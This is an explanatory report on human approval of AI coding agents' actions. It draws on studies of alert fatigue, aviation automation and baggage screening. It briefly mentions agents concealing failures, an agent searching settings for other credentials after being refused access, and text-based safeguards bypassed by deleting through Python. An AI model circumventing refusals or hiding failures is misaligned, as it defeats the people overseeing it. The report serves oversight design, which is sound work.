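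The program around the agent contributed to 218 reports, twice as many as user review did. Often this was because its rules checked the text of a command instead of its effect. For example, a rule that blocks the usual delete command doesn't stop the agent from deleting the same file with a Python program. When a rule like this doesn't block a harmful command, the user never sees an approval request and so has no chance to refuse.

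### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover habits that usage data doesn't record, such as whether someone reads a request before approving it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

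Of these developers, 76.6% said they pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% to unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. If they do what they say, they should catch more of the harmful requests when the stakes are highest than they do in general. That would help approval gates, which exist mainly for high-stakes requests. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so developers may not stay this careful through a long session. One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline he wouldn't read anything and would just test the result.

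*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files and 36% for accessing the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action this way can be reasonable, so the 64% figure doesn't measure how many developers made mistakes.

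Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Thorough code review may therefore be poor evidence that a developer also checks approval requests carefully. Code review happens after the agent has finished, when the developer can see the changes, whereas approving a request requires her to predict what a command will do. However, developers who inspected changes line by line did review four types of action more closely, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

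Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more cautious either. Of this group, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. People who give their agents more freedom may also encounter more problems, but we can't tell from a single survey which came first.

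Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. People tend to overstate how carefully they follow security advice, so the share who read each request is probably lower than the share who say they do. The first survey recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and the second discarded most of its 583 submissions because they were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise doubtful, so neither represents developers in general.

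*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by agents. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller. This looks like declining scrutiny, although a reviewer who has learned what a good agent does well could also approve more and comment less. The study covered finished code, and people may review requests to run commands differently.

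### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving each action. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code usage, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

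Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users approving each action and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the later developer survey, 57% said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed, which fits this account. The trend may also have other causes. People who reach 750 sessions were probably keener on agents from the start, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. A turn without approval stops may also contain more actions, so a higher rate of interruptions per turn doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision of each action.

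The reasons for interrupting matter more for safety than the number of interruptions. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include preventing a dangerous action. In the developer survey, 34% cited a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening, but 65% cited an agent that had misunderstood the task.

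Interrupting is a sensible way to deal with those problems in most coding work, because a developer can watch an agent take a wrong turn, stop it and go back to the earlier version of the code. Interrupting works much less well for an action that does all its damage at once. By the time the developer sees that the restore went to the live database, ten hours of orders may already be gone.

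## Why does attention to requests fade, and can it be restored?

The term "approval fatigue" covers several problems. Someone who approves a harmful request may have stopped noticing requests, stopped expecting a harmful one, trusted the agent's judgment over their own, or lost track of what the agent was doing. Any of these could help explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Each problem needs a different remedy. Most of what researchers know about them comes from studies of browser warnings, X-ray images and aircraft cockpits rather than AI agents.

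### Warnings that people stop noticing

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, studied it with brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment, in which participants heeded permission warnings much less often over time. The brain scans were consistent with this decline, which suggests that people take in less of a familiar warning, rather than reading it and deciding to ignore it. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, had already found habituation over a five-day working week.

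Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data on more than 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. People ignored only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity, and as many as 70.2% of Chrome's, according to the security company Bitdefender. But most people rarely see a warning about malicious software, whereas a coding agent can send dozens of requests in one task, nearly all of them harmless. The lower browser rates are therefore probably a best case for approval requests.

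Hospital software produces far more warnings. When a clinician orders a drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record, an alert appears, which the clinician can override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 such alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions.

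An override can be the right decision, even when it looks like habituation. The most common reason clinicians gave for these overrides was that they had noted the problem and would take precautions. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined another set of alerts, which warned about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% of the rest. Clinicians who were clicking by reflex would have overridden both groups at similar rates. These clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again.

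Override rates also vary widely between hospitals. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites rates of 49% to 96% from other studies, but physicians in its own data from Saudi Arabia overrode only 22% to 29% of alerts. A low override rate shows that people can keep responding to alerts in their daily work, though it doesn't prove that they judged each alert well.

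### Harm too rare to expect

Someone who looks at every request may still miss the harmful ones because they are so rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated X-ray images of baggage for dangerous items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that they were four times as likely to miss an item when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a similar result from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one agent request in a thousand is harmful, harmful requests are as rare as the items that players usually missed.

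A person may miss a target because they can't tell it from harmless objects, which researchers call low sensitivity, or because they require so much evidence before reporting a target that they dismiss a real one. Chen and Howe report that rarity consistently makes people require more evidence, while studies disagree about whether it also lowers sensitivity. Requiring more evidence is reasonable when targets are almost always absent, but it is risky when a single missed target can destroy a database.

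Reading a command differs somewhat from searching an image, because a reader can see a dangerous command and not understand it. Yan's participants also did no better when a filter made unwanted actions a larger share of the requests. But such actions were common with and without the filter, so the comparison provides little evidence about harm that occurs once in a thousand requests.

### Accepting the machine's answer

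Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect an alert person reading the first request of the day. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an experiment with a cockpit aid that proposed flight routes. When the aid failed to consider where dangerous weather was heading, pilots often followed its risky routes. To reject such a route, a pilot had to notice this omission. Olson cites the case as an example of software whose reasoning is too complex for the operator to check.

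Developers take similar shortcuts with agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents, including *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). These developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are usually right, so the developers had little reason to abandon them before something went wrong.

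Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. An approval request always shows the agent's answer first. An engineer who reads "restore the midnight backup" before looking at the server is already considering whether to restore the backup rather than working out what is wrong with the server.

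### Losing track of what the automation is doing

An approver also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what it implies. The closest experiment to an approval gate is probably in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed goals and actions, and the pilots could refuse them. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instructions included incompatible goals or the automation carried them out inappropriately.

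The pilots often didn't notice the conflict, especially when they were short of time, and so didn't stop the automation. They were worst at catching mistakes in how the automation carried out an instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. This is worrying for AI agents, because doing more than the user asked is a common way for them to cause harm. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since the pilots were trained professionals and flew only eight descents.

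Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Olson explains that pilots tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect. For example, a flight computer may delete the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't look for it. A developer whose agent is repairing a login page may likewise check the login page and miss a change to the payment settings.

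People can miss an error even when the information they need is on the screen. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers. Distrusting the automation doesn't help much either. Olson found that pilots with low trust in automated systems were worse at detecting conflicts, as were those with high trust in air traffic control.

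Automation can reduce situation awareness by taking over work that kept people informed. In another simulator study, software loaded air traffic control's instructions directly into the aircraft's systems. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot.

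A real accident, the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, resembles the risky-step case even more closely. The crew meant to fly to a navigation point called Rozo but entered only "R". The flight computer matched this to a beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction, and turned the aircraft around. The crew were in a hurry and took almost a minute to notice, while the aircraft was descending among mountains. Like the settings file that contained the live database's address, the entry was valid but referred to the wrong place.

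Automation can also improve awareness. Olson cites studies in which pilots using an autopilot detected failures better because it reduced their workload without hiding what the aircraft was doing. Other research suggests that pilots relieved of detailed control may better understand the whole route. An agent that handles routine steps could leave a developer more time to think about the risky ones, as long as she can still see what it has done.

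### Bainbridge's irony, applied to agents

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and follows the situation, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases the system can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

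Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's user is usually both a worker with a task to finish and the overseer who is supposed to stop the agent from doing damage. These roles conflict because each refusal delays the user's own work. The developer who wants her test data has a reason to approve the restore that will provide it. As overseer, she would also have to judge the command as an expert, remember the agent's earlier steps, and anticipate what could go wrong. They recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the action. This removes the conflict of interest, but such a person may know even less about the task.

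They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and developers count those approvals as successes, training may favour agents whose requests are easy to approve without thinking. Microsoft's advice to automate repairs that customers consistently approve carries a similar risk, even without training. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and argue that it shouldn't by itself count as permission for future actions.

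The evidence for these claims varies:

| Claim by Mitchell and colleagues | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Developers supervising agents rely on shortcuts | Research on developers who use coding agents |
| Agents sometimes conceal their failures | Tests of agents |
| Repeated approvals make users less attentive | A report by an agent's developer, users' own accounts, and research on older automation |
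| Relying on AI weakens critical thinking and skill | Studies of AI use in general, including essay writing with language models |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | An argument, supported by research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it therefore rests mainly on analogy. Testing it would require following approvers for months and measuring how accurately they judge requests with known correct answers. *Habituation at the Gate* followed code reviewers over time, but it measured how often they approved and commented, not whether their judgments were correct.

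Adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, a search engine gives its user a document to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while the work is under way. People might still adapt, since pilots and surgeons have learned harder things, but usually with much more training and feedback than an agent's user gets.

### Changing how a request looks

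Companies that sell agents have mostly responded to fatigue by sending fewer requests. Wang and colleagues define "fatigue mitigation" as ways of interrupting the user less often. Other remedies are meant to make people more attentive to the requests that remain.

The best-tested remedy for habituation is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time so that it doesn't become familiar. In the three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, people who received these warnings also became less careful, but much more slowly than those who received standard ones. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), such changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time. The advantage lasted throughout the five-day brain-scanning experiment.

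Nobody appears to have published a test of polymorphic approval requests for agents. The experiments measured whether people noticed and obeyed a warning, which is enough when obeying is the right response. An approver has to refuse some requests and allow most of them, and a new colour or layout does not help her recognise, for example, that 10.0.4.17 is the live database. People may also get used to the changes if every harmless request changes its appearance, and three weeks is too short to rule that out.

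### Making approval take more effort

Some websites make users type a project's name before deleting it, but the evidence that extra effort makes people more careful is weak. According to TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings*, bypassing a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, which may help explain why Firefox users bypassed far fewer. Firefox's warning also looked sterner, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted", so the effect of the clicks alone is unknown.

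In laboratory research, effort seems to prevent slips but not errors of judgment. Chen and Howe report that people miss rare targets in easy searches partly because they answer too quickly, and that a forced delay or a chance to correct the answer solves this. Neither remedy helps in difficult searches. In their own first experiment, people had to confirm every answer and changed it in only 2.8% of cases.

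Typing a value could catch mistakes as well as slow the approver down, depending on where she gets the value. If the request displays the server's address, she can copy it without knowing which server it is. But if she has to name the server she intends to overwrite before she sees the agent's proposal, software can compare her answer with the real target. For example, if she types "test server" and the address belongs to the live database, the software refuses the restore. The protection depends mostly on the comparison, so it works even if she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that users record their own decision before seeing the agent's, to prevent anchoring, but they give no results from trying this with agents.

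### Planting fake harmful requests

Airports deal with rare targets by adding fake ones. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspected item, the screener immediately learns whether it was fake. This makes targets more common and lets airports measure how many each screener catches.

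The planted images are a fairly good measure of how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake items also did better in the covert tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones, so a screener who catches 90% of the fake items won't necessarily catch 90% of real threats.

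Laboratory studies have had mixed results when testing whether planting fake items makes people better at finding real ones, a question the airport study didn't test. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. People then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms. Professional screeners also improved in a later experiment, and Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement continued when targets became rare again. Chen and Howe warn that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

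Chen and Howe therefore planted targets throughout a search task, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People searched for an average of 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 before deciding that an image had no target. In a second experiment, with more realistic images, correct detections and false alarms increased. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless images, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

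For an approval gate, the extra false alarms could cancel the benefit of planting requests. In the earlier break-even example, a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of good ones, and each wrong refusal costs $50. That reviewer is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than about $7,350. If planted requests double the catch rate to 27.2% but raise wrong refusals to 3%, the threshold is still about $7,350. Planting requests is more attractive if a refused agent can try another way, since a wrong refusal then costs much less than $50.

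In an experiment with paid testers, Anthropic measured attention to an agent's requests this way, planting one dangerous command in each session. Researchers haven't shown that the method restores attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when someone misses a fake request, an employer could give them a break, another task or more training. They also acknowledge that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores to judge employees' performance.

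Measuring how well an individual catches fakes would take many requests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but that an average of 214 were needed for the higher reliability they recommend when the result has consequences for the person. If 2.9% of requests were fake, as at the airport, a developer would have to answer about 3,400 requests to see 100 fakes. A heavy user of a coding agent might do that, but an engineer who approves one database restore a year will not. The fakes would also have to resemble an agent's real mistakes. Airport screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of the planted images to be unrealistic.

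### Breaks, rotation and training

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or change tasks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested the limit at an airport for four months. In the study, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual rotation. The longer sessions reduced detection only when images arrived quickly, because screeners then sped up and missed more. An earlier airport study found the same pattern. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

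Screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. This suggests that people can often work longer than 20 minutes if they choose when to stop, but it doesn't show that an hour is safe for everyone. The experiment also suggests that, for approvers, the rate of requests matters at least as much as session length.

Rotating reviewers is easier in airport screening than in software development. A new screener can judge the next bag without having seen the last one. A developer who takes over from a tired colleague is more alert but doesn't know what the agent has been doing for the past hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents, but they base this advice on research into other kinds of work.

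Having two people check the same request is also less useful than it sounds. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

Training could make people better at recognising danger rather than just more likely to refuse. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item instead of the threats, and across four experiments they learned to search effectively by ruling out what they knew to be safe. An approver could similarly learn what an agent's routine commands look like, so that an unusual one stands out. But an agent writes new commands for each task, and some dangerous ones look routine, so the method may not work as well as it does in baggage screening.

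Mitchell and colleagues recommend practising the work without AI, learning which mistakes to expect from an agent, and learning to recognise one's own fatigue. Practising without AI addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. But it takes working time, and nobody has yet measured whether it improves approval decisions about agents.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

People might pay more attention to requests that came with better explanations. The pilot experiments partly support this, since Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback for many of the missed conflicts. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations are necessary but argue that they can also increase misplaced trust. People rarely examine every detail of an explanation, which may itself be wrong, and reading it first can anchor their judgment. In chatbot studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users treated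 fluent writing and the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. These findings come from other uses of AI, so it is uncertain how strongly they apply to approval requests.

The kind of information probably matters more than the amount. A separate one-line reading showing that the disk is full would help the engineer refuse the restore more than the online shop's agent's explanation, however clear, of why it thinks the database files are corrupt.

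## What happens when the person is slow or absent?

An approval gate holds back good actions as well as harmful ones until somebody answers. During the wait, a fault may get worse, work may stall, or the situation may change so much that the approval no longer fits it. These problems need different designs, and a rule that suits stalled work can do badly in an outage.

### Three costs of delay

In the remedy case, the main drawback of waiting is that the harm grows. The online shop loses $100 for every minute its database is down, and the rate may rise, since customers who would come back after ten minutes may buy elsewhere after an hour.

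In the risky-step case, the delay usually just leaves work idle. The shop keeps selling, and the developer gets her test data late. If she is at lunch, the delay may not affect her at all.

An out-of-date approval is more dangerous because the action may have become harmful since the agent proposed it. In the break-even formula, growing harm and idle work both add to c, the cost of each request. A change in circumstances after the agent writes the request instead raises p, the chance that the action is harmful. The person's catch rate then offers little protection, because the request she reads doesn't mention the new danger.

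### Safe at 2:00, harmful at 2:40

Suppose the shop's database finishes a backup at 1:50 a.m. and fails at 1:55, with no orders in between. At 2:00 the agent asks to restore that backup. The restore would lose nothing, but the engineer on call is asleep. At 2:10 a colleague in another time zone notices that the disk is full, deletes some old logs and gets the database running. Customers start placing two orders a minute. At 2:40 the engineer wakes up, reads in the request that the database is down and the backup is complete, and approves the restore, which deletes the 60 orders placed since 2:10.

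Everything in the request was true at 2:00, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", because a program checks a condition and later acts as if it still held.

The usual remedy is to check again just before execution. The program that holds the restore can store the conditions that made it safe, in this case that the database is down and no orders have arrived since the backup. If either has changed, the program discards the approval and sends a new request. It also has to block new orders before it checks, or one could arrive between the check and the restore.

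Rechecking covers only the conditions somebody thought to store. Letting approvals expire gives some protection against other changes, but the time limit has to start when the agent last looked at the database. A ten-minute limit starting at 2:40, when the engineer answered, would have let the restore through, while one starting at 2:00 would have stopped it.

Short time limits also reject sound approvals. If engineers usually take 15 minutes to answer, a ten-minute limit expires before most of their answers arrive, and every replacement request adds to approval fatigue. It would be better to update the request when the person opens it. The engineer would then have seen at 2:40 that the shop was taking orders again. Similarly, an engineer at GitHub in 2018 would have seen that the network was back after 43 seconds.

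### Choosing a default

These precautions make a late answer safer, but the system also needs a rule for when no answer comes.

| If nobody answers | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait indefinitely | Idle work that nobody needs soon | A fault continues, or the approval goes out of date |
| Cancel | Optional actions in a situation that changes quickly | The task stops half-finished |
| Act anyway | Harm that grows fast, when a mistaken action does little damage | Harmful actions go ahead whenever the person is away |
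| Take a smaller, reversible step | Harm that grows, when the full action is irreversible | The step may not be enough |
| Ask someone else | Decisions that need judgment, when a colleague knows the system | Each handover takes time |

For the shop's restore, review by an engineer who catches 90% of the mistakes was worth $4,500 per request. Waiting costs $100 a minute, so a 45-minute wait would cancel out that benefit.

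Only the remaining wait matters, since the shop can't recover what it has already lost. But the time already spent waiting helps predict how much longer the wait will last. An engineer who normally answers in ten minutes and hasn't answered in 40 has probably slept through the alarm. If she will wake in six hours, waiting for her costs another $36,000, whereas letting the agent run the restore costs $5,000 on average, since one restore in ten destroys $50,000 worth of orders.

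A reversible step may be better than either waiting for the person or acting immediately. Copying a damaged database to another disk might take five minutes and cost $500 in lost sales. If the agent then restores a backup and that turns out to be a mistake, engineers can recover the orders from the copy in the morning.

Asking someone else helps only if that person can judge the request. If three people are asked in turn and each has ten minutes to respond, the third sees the request after 20 minutes, when the shop has lost $2,000. That person may also know the database least. Alerting all three at once is faster, but each may assume that another is dealing with it.

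### Acting before the pilot can

Acting without an answer is easiest to justify when people can't respond in time and a mistaken action does almost no harm. In the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, for example, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for about three quarters of pilot deaths. Cockpit warnings didn't solve the problem, because a disoriented or unconscious pilot can't act on them.

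In 2014 the Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

In May 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived at over 600 knots while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

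The system acts only at the last moment, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and a needless activation usually leads to only a few seconds of climbing. A needless database restore could erase ten hours of orders. The F-16's record therefore supports automatic action for steps such as starting extra servers, but it's a poor argument for letting an agent overwrite a database because nobody answered.

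### What agent products do

Claude Code ends the run if it needs to ask a person but can't. When its automatic reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the model and asks the user. According to Anthropic, it terminates the process instead if it is running "headless" (without a user interface), for example inside an automated script.

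Ending the run prevents the blocked actions but can leave other work in a bad state. If an agent has changed only half the tables in a database when the run ends, the database may be worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. False alarms alone can also end a very long run. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless calls.

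Other products, such as AWS's Region switch, keep waiting, and some users rely on this. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) cites a developer who reads requests only between 8:00 and 8:30 each morning, even when they block an agent. An agent that stops at 9:00 waits 23 hours, so the program should recheck conditions before it acts on the answer.

Kin, the approval product that Fortin's article promotes, holds any requests beyond the first ten that an app sends in a minute, and the user settles them all with one answer. This saves time, but the user may approve a harmful action along with a dozen harmless ones.

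A company can also make its agents ask less often when few people are available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass a case to staff. This is reasonable for questions about a booking, but for dangerous actions it would mean less human review at night and during emergencies, when a mistake may go unnoticed for longest.

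### One person, twelve agents

A request can wait 40 minutes even when the person is awake. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes and then needs a decision that takes a person four minutes. In the table, the agents' requests are evenly spaced, and an agent counts as idle while the person is deciding.

| Agents | Minutes between one agent's requests | Time each agent is idle | Decisions per hour |
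|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 29% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 15 |
| 8 | 32 | 69% | 15 |
| 12 | 48 | 79% | 15 |

A person who takes four minutes over each of these decisions can make 15 an hour, and four agents are enough to keep that person fully occupied. Adding eight more agents doesn't increase the total output, but each request then waits 34 minutes before the person opens it. To keep up with all twelve, the person would have to make each decision in about 55 seconds. The temptation to rush may be more dangerous than the queue, since airport screeners sped up and missed more when images arrived quickly.

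Real requests don't arrive evenly, so queues form before the person is fully occupied. If requests arrive at random and take a varying time that averages four minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four minutes when the person is busy half the time. The wait rises to 16 minutes at 80% and 36 minutes at 90%. Someone who supervises agents therefore needs a lot of spare time to answer urgent requests quickly.

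The order in which the person answers requests also matters. If a request to repair the shop's database joins the queue behind 11 others, the person reaches it after 44 minutes, by which time the shop has lost $4,400. Taking it next would cut the wait to at most four minutes.

### Idle agents at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. It found that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Fortin says this figure covers interactive sessions, in which a person directs the agent.

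Reading faster wouldn't remove the delay. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) cites the report's estimate that someone in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. Hochstein also discusses an engineer's complaint that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. Software that puts urgent requests first therefore can't rely on how agents describe them, but it could use independent evidence, such as an alarm that the shop is down.

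The 80% figure includes time when an agent has finished a task or needs a fact, so it doesn't isolate the delay from safety approvals. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of why Claude Code stops on its own, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. These are shares of stops rather than of waiting time, and they may leave out permission prompts from the program around the model. Still, they suggest that approvals account for less than half of the idle time.

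Idle time isn't necessarily a loss either. Hochstein points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If the measure includes sessions that people leave open during meetings, some of the waiting may not delay any work that people need. Anthropic's employees also use agents unusually heavily, so other companies may see much less idle time.

Agents can spend much of their time waiting even when no person has to approve their work. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour night on one developer's project, in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app. Another agent approved their plans, and the model was working only 26% of the time. The rest included running tests, building the app and checking it in a simulator. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

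### Sharing one person's attention

Wang, Liu and Wang give a more exact way to decide when agents should ask and which one the person should answer first. In their model, each agent is missing one fact for its task. In each period the agent can search its records for the fact, do other work on the task, or wait. It can also send the person a question. The person is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period. While a question is open, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimise a combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

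Suppose the person is available half the time (a = 1/2) and two agents can't continue without an answer. One task loses 4 per period of delay and the other loses 1. The person should first answer the agent whose task loses more. The other agent then waits an extra 1/a = 2 periods on average, which adds a loss of 2. The paper calls this extra loss the pairwise price of shared attention.

The best order for answering requests is less obvious when an agent might find the answer itself. In another example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the fact it needs in its records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task needs a fact that only the person knows, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its fact without help, leaving the person free for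 the third task. Ranking each request by its own urgency can't produce both orders.

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so the Pairwise Coordination Policy calculates the exact loss for each task as if it had a person to itself, then adds a penalty for each pair of tasks that share a person. It chooses the step with the lowest estimated total.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. With 48 tasks, it cost 59% less than always asking about the most urgent task.

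The researchers also tested the policy with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers, with a script standing in for the person. The agents made all 640 choices correctly. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11% less than a version that ignored the other agents, averaged over ten cases that varied widely. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two versions cost the same.

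An agent with other work to do may do better to ask at once, even if it ends up asking more often, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one of the paper's examples, asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% but lowers the total cost.

The paper studies questions about missing facts rather than safety approvals, which affects how much of it applies here. An agent can look up a delivery deadline in old orders, but it shouldn't look for a way around a missing permission. Anthropic has recorded an agent searching through settings for other credentials after a system refused it access. Approval requests therefore resemble the model's simplest case, in which only the person can answer. In that case, if the agents have no other work left, the best rule is for the person to start with the request whose delay would do the most harm.

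The advice to keep working and withdraw unnecessary requests does apply here. While the shop's agent waits for permission to restore the backup, it can copy the database and keep looking for the fault. If it discovers that the disk is full, it can withdraw the request before anyone approves it.

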